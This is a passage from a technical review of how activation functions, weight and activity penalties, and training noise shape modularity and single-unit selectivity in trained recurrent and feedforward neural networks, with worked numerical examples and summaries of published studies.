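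The feedforward result doesn't fully carry over to recurrent networks. Feedforward tanh networks discarded the input structure that the labels did not need, but in Tolmachev and Engel's recurrent networks, tanh fixed points retained more of the irrelevant stimulus than ReLU fixed points did. The tasks are quite different, and Alleman and colleagues found that the advantage of tanh depends on the task. When the two classes lay on opposite diagonals of a square, so that no straight line could separate them, neither activation function produced a hidden layer that resembled the labels.

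### Activation functions that make little difference

Some changes of activation function don't matter. Tolmachev and Engel consider softplus curves, (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)). When β is large, the curve is almost identical to ReLU, and they find it hard to imagine a task that would distinguish the two. As β decreases, the curve straightens, until at some point the network can no longer solve tasks that need a nonlinearity. They note that the network could lose this ability gradually or abruptly.

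*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows a similar division between activation functions, again in feedforward networks. It compares networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Networks with ReLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU (GELU and SiLU) and a quadratic function all learned the same wave-like algorithm. Replacing their weights with an idealised version built from cosine waves preserved nearly all of their accuracy. The tanh networks were 99.6% accurate as trained, but the same replacement reduced their accuracy to 0.8%. Their trained weights still had regular structure, so they had apparently learned a somewhat different algorithm.

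In models of the hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation and memory, the activation function's effect depends on what the researcher measures. *Leakage and Second-Order Dynamics Improve Hippocampal RNN Replay* (2026) lists several studies, some of them about grid cells, that reported no notable difference between ReLU and tanh. It also notes that Levenstein and colleagues used tanh for most of their results but switched to ReLU when they wanted sparse units that respond at particular locations.

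Changing the activation function can preserve some features of a network's dynamics but not others. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (2026) studies replay, in which a network trained on movement through space later produces similar sequences of activity on its own. Most of its experiments use ReLU-like or linear units, but some repeat the main tests with tanh and all other settings unchanged. Momentum, a term that keeps the network's state moving in its current direction, sped up replay in both the original and the tanh networks. Adaptation, which weakens units that have recently been active, slowed replay in the original networks but had no noticeable effect on its speed in the tanh networks.

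## Do penalties on the weights create modules?

In the networks trained on 20 tasks, L1 penalties on the weights changed the number of functional clusters much less than the activation function did. But those clusters are defined by shared activity, while a weight penalty acts on the wiring, so any structure it creates is most likely to appear as densely wired structural modules. Researchers use "regularisation" for several weight penalties with quite different effects.

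### Two inputs and three penalties

Suppose a unit needs a total drive of 1 from two inputs. A weight of 1 supplies a drive of 1 on the first input and 0.8 on the second, so the weights must satisfy w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1.

With L1, the penalty is 1 for using only the first input, 1.25 for using only the second, and in between for mixtures with positive weights. It is therefore smallest with a weight of 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, so it penalises one large weight more than two moderate ones. It is smallest when the weights are proportional to the usefulness of the inputs, which gives 1/1.64 = 0.61 and 0.8/1.64 = 0.49.

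The difference comes from the slopes of the penalties. L1 pulls a weight towards zero with the same force however small the weight is, so a connection that contributes too little disappears. L2's pull is proportional to the weight, so it makes weak connections weaker but rarely removes them.

A distance-based penalty multiplies each absolute weight by the distance between the two units it connects. If the first input is twice as far away as the second, the penalty is 2 for using only the first input and 1.25 for using only the second. The solution with the lowest penalty now drops the first input, even though it is more useful, purely because the modeller placed it farther away.

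| Penalty | Weight on input 1 (usefulness 1) | Weight on input 2 (usefulness 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 |
| L2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Distance-based, input 1 twice as far away | 0 | 1.25 |

Many papers use L2 and weight decay as synonyms. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each training step, and an L2 penalty does the same under plain gradient descent. The two differ under Adam. If the L2 penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides each weight's gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by the typical size of that weight's gradients. If two equal weights have task gradients of about 1 and about 0.01, a weak penalty shrinks the second weight about 100 times faster than the first.

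Decoupled weight decay, used in the optimiser AdamW, applies the shrinkage separately from the rescaled gradient, so every weight shrinks by the same proportion at each step. This changes the final weights as well as the path training takes to reach them. Training settles roughly where the rescaled task gradient balances the decay, which amounts to an L2 penalty that is stronger for weights with larger gradients. Unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, this one would change if the weight axes were rotated. When a paper reports only "weight decay" with Adam, the term may refer to either decoupled decay or an ordinary L2 penalty.

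L1 is the obvious candidate for creating modules because it removes connections, but sparsity alone can account for some of the rise in the modularity score Q under a penalty. If training left each of 100 units connected to just one randomly chosen partner, the 50 pairs would have a Q of 0.98, but they would not be modules in any useful sense because the pairing had nothing to do with the task.

When modules form, the penalty may have revealed a division in the task by removing unneeded connections between parts of the network, or it may have imposed a division of its own, as the distance-based penalty does in the example. Changing the tasks and the penalty separately can distinguish these cases, because boundaries that come from the tasks should change with the tasks.

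### Twenty tasks on a grid

Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, placed 400 recurrent units on a 20-by-20 grid and trained them on the same 20 tasks. Their loss was

L = task error + λ (Σ|all weights and biases| + A Σᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|)

where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between units i and j. Setting λ to 0 gives a network without a penalty, and setting A to 0 gives ordinary L1. The full method, brain-inspired modular training, uses both terms and also swaps the positions of units during training whenever this reduces the connection cost.

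The researchers grouped the units into functional clusters by task variance, then tested whether units in the same cluster sat close together on the grid, a property they call anatomical modularity. They measured the spatial extent of the clusters and the fraction of isolated units, those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the units that mattered for the tasks 10,000 times.

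Only the networks trained with the distance-based method, and not those trained with L1 alone or no penalty, differed clearly from the shuffled ones. The method left only about 100 units in use and did not harm performance. The strongest connections in these networks were mostly local, but a second group of fairly strong ones spanned longer distances, probably linking different modules.

The negative result for L1 does not rule out modules in the wiring. Liu and colleagues point out that units in a fully connected network are interchangeable, so nothing in L1 training encourages similar units to be near each other. Even an L1 network with perfectly separate modules would therefore look scattered on the grid. One could test for modules by computing Q, which ignores position, or by moving the units of a trained L1 network to the positions that minimise its wiring length and then repeating the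 spatial measurements.

The swapping step also makes the positive result harder to interpret. Swapping two units along with their connections only relabels them, so some of the anatomical order could come from sorting clusters that would have formed anyway. The experiment introduces swapping and the distance cost together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

The clusters reflect differences between the tasks, but the penalty imposed their arrangement in space. Liu and colleagues note that a network can solve these 20 tasks with no recurrent connections except those from each unit to itself, so the tasks do not require dense groups of interconnected units. They also found similar spatial clusters with 84 harder tasks that do need connections between units. The distance-based method achieved a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than L1 in the original grid experiment,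 but about the same trade-off in the experiment with harder tasks and in another with the units along a line.

### Spatially embedded networks and their L1 controls

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues also placed units in space in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023). Their system developed some key characteristics of human brains, according to the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023). These included modular wiring and mixed selectivity, as Sheeran, Ham and colleagues recount in the group's follow-up, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024).

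The penalty on a connection in these networks is |Wᵢⱼ| Dᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, where Dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two units and Cᵢⱼ is their communicability. Communicability measures how easily signals can pass between two units along all routes through the network, with longer routes counting for less. A connection of a given weight is therefore penalised more if it is long or if its units already communicate well. The control networks have the L1 penalty |Wᵢⱼ|. Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks with only the distance factor or only the communicability factor.

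Each network had 100 units arranged in a 5 × 5 × 4 box. The task came from the 2023 study. The network received a goal location in one corner of a three-by-three grid for 20 time steps and had to retain it for 10 more. It then received two options for 20 steps and had to select the one closer to the goal. Sheeran and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of each kind, with gradually stronger penalties, and present those that were more than 90% accurate.

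Modularity (Q) rose during training in both the L1 and the spatially embedded networks, but it rose more in the embedded ones, as it had in 2023. So L1 networks can become more modular without any information about position. However, every group had some penalty, so the comparison can't show whether L1 caused the rise in the L1 networks or whether learning the task alone would have produced it.

The L1 and spatially embedded networks were also modular in different ways. Sheeran and colleagues measured the entropy of the weights, which is low if a few connections hold most of the total strength and high if the strength is spread evenly. Among embedded networks, those with higher Q had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. The researchers infer that L1 allows many different modular arrangements, and that spatial embedding restricts training to a small subset of them.

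Sheeran and colleagues then trained networks of spiking units, which communicate in brief pulses, to recognise spoken digits. The embedded networks again became more modular than the L1 ones. They conclude that the penalty determines this structure, rather than the task or the type of unit. Two tasks are a small sample, but the wiring also indicates that the penalty imposed at least part of the division into modules. Longer connections tended to be weaker in the embedded networks, with a correlation between length and strength of −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. The L1 networks showed no such pattern.

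The weaker correlation at the end of training could mean that learning the task counteracts the penalty's effect. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes a similar sequence in networks with a brain-like layout, where the geometry first shaped the connections and learning the task then partly undid that effect.

*Paying the Price for Reach* (2025) shows more directly how the modeller can control modularity. It varied the strength of a similar spatial penalty in networks trained on a foraging task. All reached high accuracy, but stronger penalties made them more modular. Networks of 100 or more units also responded differently to strong penalties than networks of 50 units. A researcher who trained only one of these networks could not attribute its degree of modularity to the foraging task.

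### Penalties without positions

L1 and L2 penalties use no information about how the units are arranged, so something else must determine the boundaries of any modules they produce. The most detailed comparisons come from feedforward networks.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained 270 feedforward networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLU units, to recognise handwritten digits. They varied the strength of an L2 penalty, an L1 penalty and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. They discarded 21 networks with accuracy below 80%. They computed Q from the similarity between units instead of from the connections, so their modules are functional clusters.

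Lange and colleagues predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many units, that L1 would raise it, and that L2 would barely affect it. Dropout raised Q more than either penalty did. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near-copies of one another, perhaps so that one could substitute for another that was switched off. The higher Q therefore reflected redundancy imposed by the training method. Lange and colleagues also doubt that digit recognition has an obvious modular solution for training to reveal.

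L1 had a surprisingly weak effect, and L2 raised modularity (Q), contrary to the prediction that it would cause no change. That prediction relied on L2's invariance to rotation, but ReLU units break that symmetry.

The freedom to rescale ReLU units suggests another explanation. If a hidden unit has one incoming weight u and one outgoing weight v, its contribution to the output is proportional to p = uv. Many pairs of u and v give the same p, and the smallest value of u² + v² among them is 2|p|. An L2 penalty on both weights therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the contribution. If each of the two inputs in the earlier example passed through its own ReLU unit, an L2 penalty would also lead to contributions of 1 and 0.

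When a unit has many incoming and outgoing weights, the same calculation applies to the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. Two identical units that each make half the contribution therefore have the same total L2 penalty as one unit that makes all of it. So L2 can reduce the number of different response patterns without reducing the number of units that share each pattern, and groups of similar units would raise Q. The argument is only approximate for recurrent networks, because each recurrent weight is outgoing for one unit and incoming for another.

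The clusters also depended on the similarity measure. Those based on units' responses to the inputs had little in common with those based on units' effects on the outputs. A penalty can raise both scores without producing one set of modules that appears under both measures.

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) compared penalties of the form Σ|w|^γ, with γ equal to 0.5, 1 (L1) or 2 (L2). Their main network was also feedforward, with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units. Its inputs were two binary numbers, a and b, and it had to compute a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), each on its own set of outputs. They set each weight to zero in turn and measured the change in the outputs to see which weights mattered for which function. They summarised the result in a score M between 0 and 1, where 1 means that every important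 weight matters for only one function.

With no penalty, the median M in the deepest block of hidden-layer weights was 0.28 at the end of training. An L1 penalty of strength 1 raised it to 0.48, and a strength of 5 raised it to 0.88. The first block remained much less specialised. Penalty exponents of 0.5 and 1 gave small sets of weights that could perform one function after the researchers removed most of the other weights. L2 gave larger sets, less accurate performance and lower M in the deeper blocks.

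In this comparison, changing the exponent also changes the strength of the penalty. At the same strength setting, the penalty on a weight of 0.1 is 0.01 with L2, 0.10 with L1 and 0.32 with an exponent of 0.5. Some of L2's apparent disadvantage could therefore come from its weaker penalty on small weights. Comparing networks with equal accuracy and equal total weight would help separate the effect of the exponent from that of the penalty's strength.

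Shi and colleagues make a stronger case than the spatial studies do that the penalty revealed a division. Their penalty did not specify which weights should go together, so the boundaries could plausibly have come from the five functions. But the researchers had also given each function its own outputs, and specialisation was strongest near those outputs. The division in the hidden layers may therefore reflect one already built into the architecture.

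None of these results concerns recurrent networks, since the only other model Shi and colleagues tested was a small transformer. For recurrent networks, they cite *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, which varied how tasks were taught. Networks trained on several tasks became more modular than networks trained on one, especially when the tasks exceeded what the network could represent. Networks taught the tasks incrementally became the most modular.

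*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) also found that modules specialised more readily when resources were tightly limited, but only if the features of the environment were meaningfully separable. On this evidence, a penalty could work mainly by discouraging shared or redundant connections, while the tasks determine which functions can separate. Whether densely wired modules perform separate functions is a further question.

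### Do modules need an incentive?

Turner and Barak (2023) argue in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* that modules may not appear in recurrent networks without a specific incentive. They trained tanh networks on pairs of simple tasks. In one task, the network received pulses of varying size and had to hold one of two values between them, which requires two stable fixed points. Other tasks required oscillations or memory of a continuous value. Each task had its own input and output channels, and all tasks had the same input and output statistics.

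In gated training, only one task was active on each trial, and the loss ignored the other task's output. The networks used the same region of state space for both tasks. When both tasks needed the same kind of dynamics, such as two fixed points, their activity overlapped completely. A linear classifier failed to separate the two tasks' activity in nearly all the networks. In orthogonal training, the inactive task's output had to stay at zero, and the networks developed separate attractors.

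This small change in the loss matters, for example, when a network learns two one-bit memory tasks, A and B. In gated training, the network can store either bit as a state s or −s, and both outputs can read the same state. Output B then also changes during task A, but the loss doesn't penalise this. If output B has to be zero during task A, the network can't use the same state for both tasks, because a fixed linear readout would have to map s to 1 in task B and to 0 in task A. The network therefore needs a second direction in its state space.

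Turner and Barak trace the sharing to the order in which attractors form. At the start of training, the origin is the only stable state. When a pair of fixed points appears away from it, the recurrent dynamics draw activity from both tasks towards that pair. If this reduces the error on both tasks, little is left to make another pair form. With two to six memory tasks, gated networks developed only one unstable direction at the origin, while in orthogonal training the number of unstable directions grew with the number of tasks.

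Turner and Barak took networks with separate attractors and continued training them with the gated loss and added noise. The attractors stayed separate, so both arrangements are possible under the gated loss, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

These results seem to conflict with the functional clusters in the 20-task networks, many of which formed without any weight penalty. The activation function explains part of the conflict. Turner and Barak used tanh, and the tanh networks trained on 20 tasks mostly had no more than two clusters either.

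The two studies also measured different things. Turner and Barak tested whether two tasks occupy different parts of state space, whereas the 20-task study tested whether tasks use different units. Two tasks can use perpendicular directions in state space while every unit takes part in both, as in a rotated linear network. A search for selective units would then find none.

*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) finds something similar in networks trained on 11 tasks of the same family. For a pair of tasks with no computation in common, only 30% of the units in tanh networks were specialised, and most contributed similarly to both tasks. The researchers could still separate the functions by searching for suitable combinations of units. Softplus networks were modular even at the level of single units. A search over combinations has more freedom than a count of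 selective units, so such results need a comparison with untrained networks. If the results hold up, tanh cannot be the only reason Turner and Barak found shared attractors, because tanh networks separate other tasks.

The task set probably explains much of the rest. In the 20-task networks, different tasks share the same outputs. Some tasks require a response towards the stimulus and others a response away from it, so the same stimulus must produce different outputs, and therefore different internal states. If each task had its own outputs, a single state could serve both, with one readout giving the direction of the stimulus and the other its opposite. Turner and Barak note that a shared output forces states apart in this way, and they gave each task separate channels to avoid it.

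So the 20-task networks had an incentive to separate their tasks, but it came from the shared outputs, not from a penalty on the weights. Because of the shared outputs, the tasks need different states but not different units, and the activation function seems to determine whether the separation lines up with single units. Training softplus networks on Turner and Barak's gated tasks would test this account. If it is right, the two tasks should share attractors in those networks too, and the units should not form a separate cluster for each task.

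## When does penalising activity give each unit a single job?

In the earlier example with two ReLU units, mixing two inputs in each unit required a constant extra input, which raised the activity penalty. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) extended this idea to any number of independent variables, with a theorem that states when the code with the lowest penalty gives each unit a single variable.

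### Two variables in two units

Suppose a network has to hold two variables, a and b, in such a way that a linear readout can recover both. Each has a mean of zero and ranges from −1 to 1. A separate code uses the activities

z₁ = a + 1, z₂ = b + 1

and a mixed code uses

z₁ = (a + b)/√2 + d, z₂ = (a − b)/√2 + d

where d is the smallest shift that keeps both units from going negative. Apart from the shifts, the two codes differ only by a rotation and a reflection, so an L2 weight penalty does not favour either.

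The mean squared activity of a unit is its variance plus the square of its mean. Rotation leaves the total variance unchanged, so the penalties of the two codes can differ only because of the shifts. If a and b are independent and uniformly distributed, the pair (a, b) fills a square and each variable has a variance of 1/3. The separate code then has a penalty of 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67. In the mixed code, a + b can fall to −2, so d must be 2/√2 = 1.41 and the penalty is 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67.

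If the units could go negative, neither code would need a shift and both would incur an activity penalty of 0.67. Without the penalty, the size of the shift wouldn't matter. The preference for separate units therefore comes from the combination of the penalty and the activation function.

### The proof for many variables

Whittington and colleagues assume any number of independent variables e₁, e₂ and so on, each with mean zero, the same variance σ² and the same range from −m to m. The activity of unit j is a weighted sum of them plus a shift:

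zⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ eₖ + dⱼ

No unit may go negative, and the variances of all the units must add up to a constant V, which stops the network from saving energy by falling silent. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The total mean squared activity is V plus the sum of the squared shifts. V cannot change, so the cheapest code is the one with the smallest squared shifts.
2. Because the variables are independent, they can all take their worst values for unit j at the same moment. The smallest shift that keeps the unit from going negative is therefore m Σₖ |wⱼₖ|.
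3. Squaring this sum gives the squares of the individual weights plus the products of different weights. V determines the total of the squares, so only the products can still vary.

This gives

mean squared activity = (1 + m²/σ²) V + m² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |wⱼₖ| |wⱼₗ|

The last term is zero if every unit has at most one non-zero weight, and positive otherwise. In the example with the square, m is 1, σ² is 1/3 and V is 2/3, so the first term is 2.67 and mixing adds 2.

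Holding the total variance constant still lets the network drop variables, because a single unit carrying e₁ would satisfy this constraint. In a second theorem, Whittington and colleagues instead require a linear readout to reproduce some data exactly, with a constant sum of squared readout weights. The data can be a mixture of the variables, as long as the mixing keeps them perpendicular and equally strong. Each variable then has one or more units to itself. It can have several because four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the readout weights, incur exactly the same penalty as the original.

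Whittington and colleagues tested this in feedforward networks with one hidden layer of 188 units, which received a rotated mixture of six independent variables. The hidden units specialised when training combined non-negativity with penalties on activity and on weights. When any of the three was removed, units responded to a mix of variables. The weight penalty is necessary because a network could otherwise shrink its activity and compensate with large weights.

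### Range matters more than independence

Independence matters most in step 2, where all the variables take their worst values at once. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that dependent variables can still favour separate units, as long as their extreme values can occur together.

If (a, b) is uniform on the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 1 instead of the square, each variable still ranges from −1 to 1 and the two are still uncorrelated, but one can be extreme only when the other is near zero. The variance of each falls to 1/6. The separate code still needs shifts of 1, so its penalty is 2 × (1/6 + 1) = 2.33. In the mixed code, a + b never falls below −1, so a shift of 1/√2 = 0.71 is enough and the penalty is 2 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 1.33.

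| Possible values of (a, b), uniformly distributed | Separate code | Mixed code | Either code if units can go negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, −1 to 1 | 2.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Disc of radius 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| Diamond, \|a\| + \|b\| ≤ 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The disc looks the same after any rotation, so the two codes incur the same activity penalty. In the diamond, a + b and a − b are the variables that can take extreme values in any combination. Each unit of the "mixed" code therefore still has a single job, although a researcher testing its selectivity for a and b would miss this.

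Separate units can still give a lower penalty when the variables are strongly dependent. Suppose (a, b) takes only the four corner values of the square, with probability 0.4 for each corner where a and b agree and 0.1 for each corner where they differ. The correlation between a and b is 0.6, but the penalty is 4 for the separate code and 6 for the mixed code.

Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact condition for linear codes with more units than variables. Let sₖ be variable k with its mean subtracted and its sign chosen so that its lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. The cheapest code is fully separate if, and only if, every set of weights w that mixes variables satisfies

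(min Σₖ wₖsₖ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σₖ (wₖ min sₖ)²

The left side is the squared shift of a mixed unit plus a correction for correlations between the variables. The right side is the sum of the squared shifts of the separate units that could replace the mixed unit. If even one set of weights violates the inequality, some mixing lowers the loss. The condition does not include the strength of the weight penalty.

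For two uncorrelated variables that each range from −1 to 1, the separate code has the lowest penalty if the outline of their possible values encloses the whole circle of radius 1. One can therefore cut all four corners off the square of possible values, removing up to about 17% of its area, before a mixed code has a lower penalty. Whittington and Dorrell call this property of the inputs "square-ness".

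### Recurrent networks that produce two rhythms

Dorrell and colleagues applied the idea to recurrent networks that had to produce two cosine waves of different frequencies. If one wave is exactly twice as fast as the other and the two peak together, the fast wave is at its peak whenever the slow one is at its lowest. A unit with activity cos t + 0.25 cos 2t + d then needs a shift d of only 0.75, with a square of 0.56. Separate units would need shifts of 1 and 0.25, whose squares add up to 1.06. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, the troughs eventually come arbitrarily close to coinciding. The mixed unit then needs a shift of 1.25, with a square of 1.56, so separate units now incur the smaller penalty. Over a long period the waves are uncorrelated in both cases, so correlation can't explain the difference.

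They predicted that units would mix two frequencies when one is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separate them otherwise. For ratios such as 3:2, they proved the separation only for waves with a particular alignment in time, and relied on numerical evidence for other alignments.

Their linear networks had 16 units and were trained with a penalty on squared activity and another on negative activity. After 30,000 training steps, they measured how much of each unit's activity occurred at each of the two task frequencies. The activity of the most mixed unit in a representative network contained both frequencies when one was double the other, but essentially only one in the other two cases.

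A second experiment used 16 ReLU units and a task that a linear network cannot perform. The network received pulses at two frequencies and had to produce waves at their sum and difference, which requires multiplication. The same pattern appeared even though the theorem covers only linear codes, and the pattern depended on the ratio of the output frequencies.

To test less regular signals, Dorrell and colleagues trained 64-unit ReLU networks to imitate tanh networks with two hidden units. They chose the tanh network's inputs at every step to control which combinations of activity its two units produced. Removing the corners of the joint distribution of the two units' activity made the ReLU networks less modular. Correlating the two activities but keeping the corners left modularity largely intact. Making the corners rarer reduced modularity, but more slowly than removing them did.

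### Position, rewards and objects

Another experiment separates range from independence more clearly. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks to track an agent's position in a room and its displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. Raising the proportion of rooms with fixed places made position and displacement more dependent on each other, but they stayed in separate units until every room had fixed places. Some combinations of position and displacement became impossible only at that point.

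An earlier model from Whittington and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. It simulated worlds of 256 locations with up to eight objects. The researchers optimised the activity at each location directly, rather than training a recurrent network over time, and added a loss term that made each movement change the activity through a weight matrix, as in a recurrent network. When the objects moved between worlds, the ReLU version developed separate populations of units for location and objects, while the version without ReLU developed only one population. In a single world with fixed objects, the spatial responses warped towards the objects. Fixing the objects made their positions both dependent on location and restricted in range, so either could have caused the warping. Both papers use their results to explain why rewards distort spatial cells in some rodent experiments but not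 in others.

Dorrell and colleagues also show how a researcher can mistake a separate code for a mixed one. They trained a linear recurrent network to track its displacement from three objects. The objects' positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each unit came to encode a single object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that units encoding the third responded to both of the others, because the positions were correlated. The paper's modularity score avoids this problem among the variables it includes, but a missing variable can still make a unit look mixed. The score measures how much information a unit carries about each variable when all the others are known, then compares the largest of these amounts with their sum.

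### ReLU units can avoid the baseline

Both theories compare codes in which activity is a linear function of the variables plus a shift. A ReLU network can also represent the variable *a* with two units, one active when *a* is positive and the other when *a* is negative, and neither needs a baseline.

The published version of Whittington and colleagues' second theorem did not exclude such codes. Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error, and the corrected paper includes a counterexample with four units:

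max(0, u), max(0, −u), max(0, v), max(0, −v)

where u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2. Every unit depends on both variables. If a and b are uniform on the square, this code costs 0.67, while the best linear code with the same sum of squared readout weights costs 1.33. (The linear code costs half as much as in the earlier example because its squared readout weights add up to twice as much.)

Replacing u and v with a and b in the counterexample gives an unmixed code that also has a penalty of 0.67, so the counterexample does not show that mixing is better. The squared activities of each opposed pair add up to the square of the variable it represents, and u² + v² always equals a² + b². For codes made of opposed pairs, a squared activity penalty is therefore the same whether units are separate or mixed, whatever the range of the variables, and rotational symmetry returns even though no unit is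 ever negative.

Many trained ReLU networks develop specialised units, but the theorem can explain this only where the units' activity varies around a baseline. Counting the opposed pairs in trained networks would show how much of the specialisation the theorem leaves unexplained.

The form of the penalty also matters. Whittington and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty, which adds up absolute activities, did not separate independent variables. The example with the square suggests why. If units can go negative, the mean absolute activity is 1.00 for the separate code and 0.94 for the mixed one, so the penalty slightly favours mixing. With non-negative units and the necessary shifts, the figures are 2.00 and 2.83, so the penalty favours the separate code. Dorrell and colleagues proved that, for variables that can take their extreme values together, separate codes have the lowest penalty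 when activity is raised to any power greater than 1. For absolute activity, they proved only that splitting a mixed unit into separate ones does not increase the penalty.

### Which variables have to be readable?

Mixed units in context-dependent decision-making do not contradict the theory, which applies to variables that a linear readout must be able to recover. The output in that task reports only the choice, so the readout never has to recover the irrelevant evidence. If it had to recover both motion and colour evidence, one might expect separate units for each, because the two can take extreme values in any combination. The network must also use context to select the evidence, which a purely linear code cannot do.

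Whittington and colleagues found a related limit in feedforward networks. When they gave networks with five hidden layers a nonlinear version of their inputs, only the later layers separated the variables. They suggest that the early units have to mix variables to undo the nonlinearity.

A different argument applies to tasks that never occur together. In the 20-task networks, for example, the rule inputs are categories, and only one is active at a time. Whittington and colleagues prove that if the categories are equally likely and the code is non-negative, the code with the smallest penalty uses each unit for at most one category. Categories are easiest to read out when their activity patterns are perpendicular, and two non-negative patterns can be perpendicular only if they share no active units. In a feedforward test with six categories, a sparsity penalty was also enough to separate the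 categories.

This result is consistent with the functional clusters in the 20-task softplus and ReLU networks. However, most rectified tanh networks lack such clusters even though their units are also non-negative, so saturation must affect clustering in a way that the theory leaves out.

### From the cheapest code to a trained network

Dorrell and colleagues' theorem assumes that the readout makes no errors, so even a very rare combination of values can determine which code is optimal. They illustrate this with data from the four corners of a square, one of which has a probability of 0.01. With a high enough penalty on readout errors, the optimised code was separate. When they lowered that penalty, the code became mixed, because an occasional error at the rare corner added less to the total loss than larger baselines would have.

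The balance between the activity penalty and the task error can therefore change selectivity, even though the theorem includes no such balance. A very weak penalty puts little pressure on the network to separate the variables. With a very strong one, the network may reach a lower total loss by ignoring the rare combinations that favour separation. Two researchers using the same task and type of penalty could therefore get different codes because they chose different penalty strengths.

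The theorems also describe the optimal code, which training may not reach because the result can depend on the starting point, as it did for Turner and Barak's attractors. Dorrell and colleagues' trained networks usually had the predicted form, which is encouraging, but most were small and had simple targets.

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, studied a penalty that multiplies each unit's activity by its squared outgoing weights. They trained feedforward networks with three hidden layers of 32 units to compute four unrelated functions, one for each input. The penalty produced modular wiring, but training with additive noise, which they show is equivalent to an L2 weight penalty, did not. Their leaky ReLU units pass negative inputs at a tenth of their size, so the effect may not require strictly non-negative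 activity. The penalty was less effective with tanh and sigmoid units, which they attribute to saturation.

A linear network did not become modular even with noise proportional to activity. That comparison also removed the units' constant inputs and replaced the four functions with simpler ones, so it doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. Modules appeared only with enough training data, and the amount needed grew exponentially with the number of separate functions. A network with too few examples may therefore stay mixed even if separate units would lower the activity penalty.

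## What does noise during training change, and how does it pull against the penalties?

Mante and colleagues changed the noise and the stimuli together, so they could not separate the effects of the two on their network. *Effects of noise and metabolic cost on cortical task representations* (Stroud, Wojcik and colleagues, 2025) varied the noise and the activity penalty independently. The networks in that study performed about equally well over most of the range but differed in how much irrelevant information they carried.

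### Two kinds of irrelevant information

Each trial has four half-second periods. The first is blank. In the second, one of two colours appears, and in the third it is joined by a square or a diamond, either thick or thin. In the fourth, both disappear and the network has to output whether the combination earns a reward. One colour earns it with squares and the other with diamonds, regardless of thickness, so neither colour nor shape predicts the reward alone. Colour matters only once the shape has appeared, so a network could ignore it until then without losing accuracy.

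The networks had 50 ReLU units with a time constant of 50 milliseconds and independent noise of strength σ in every unit. The loss combined the classification error in the last period with a penalty of strength λ on squared activity over the whole trial. Stroud and colleagues used five evenly spaced values of σ from 0.01 to 0.5 and five of λ from 0.0005 to 0.05. They trained ten networks for each of the 25 combinations.

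To measure what a network represented, they trained linear classifiers to read the stimuli from its activity. They tested colour at the end of the colour period and width at the end of the shape period, when each was irrelevant. Chance accuracy was 0.5.

| Noise | Activity penalty | Early colour | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | easy to decode | easy to decode |
| high | low | easy to decode | hard to decode |
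| low | high | easy to decode | hard to decode |
| medium | medium | hard to decode | hard to decode |

Average performance fell below 0.95 only where noise and penalty were both high. No combination of settings made width easier to decode than early colour, and decoding accuracy for both always stayed at least slightly above chance. In an extra test with low noise and a penalty of 0.5, ten times the largest value in the grid, colour and shape became hard to decode even while the network needed them, but their combination, which determines the reward, remained easy to decode.

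Decoding accuracy is an imperfect guide to the effect of noise, because noisier activity is harder to decode even if the weights stay the same. Measurements of the weights are therefore better evidence that training found a different solution.

### Why noise can strengthen a signal

A single linear unit shows how the two settings interact. Suppose its activity is sa plus noise of variance σ², where a is a relevant variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear readout of a has a squared error of σ²/(s² + σ²). With an activity penalty of λs², the total loss is smallest at

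s² = σ/√λ − σ²

or at zero if this expression is negative. With λ = 0.01, the best s² is 9 for σ = 1, 25 for σ = 5, 9 again for σ = 9, and 0 for σ = 10. Moderate noise makes a stronger signal worth its activity penalty, but with enough noise no affordable signal helps. A stronger penalty always reduces the signal.

Stroud and colleagues derived the same pattern in a linear model with several units, and their recurrent networks also showed it. Noise and the penalty therefore have opposite effects on a relevant signal until the noise becomes very strong.

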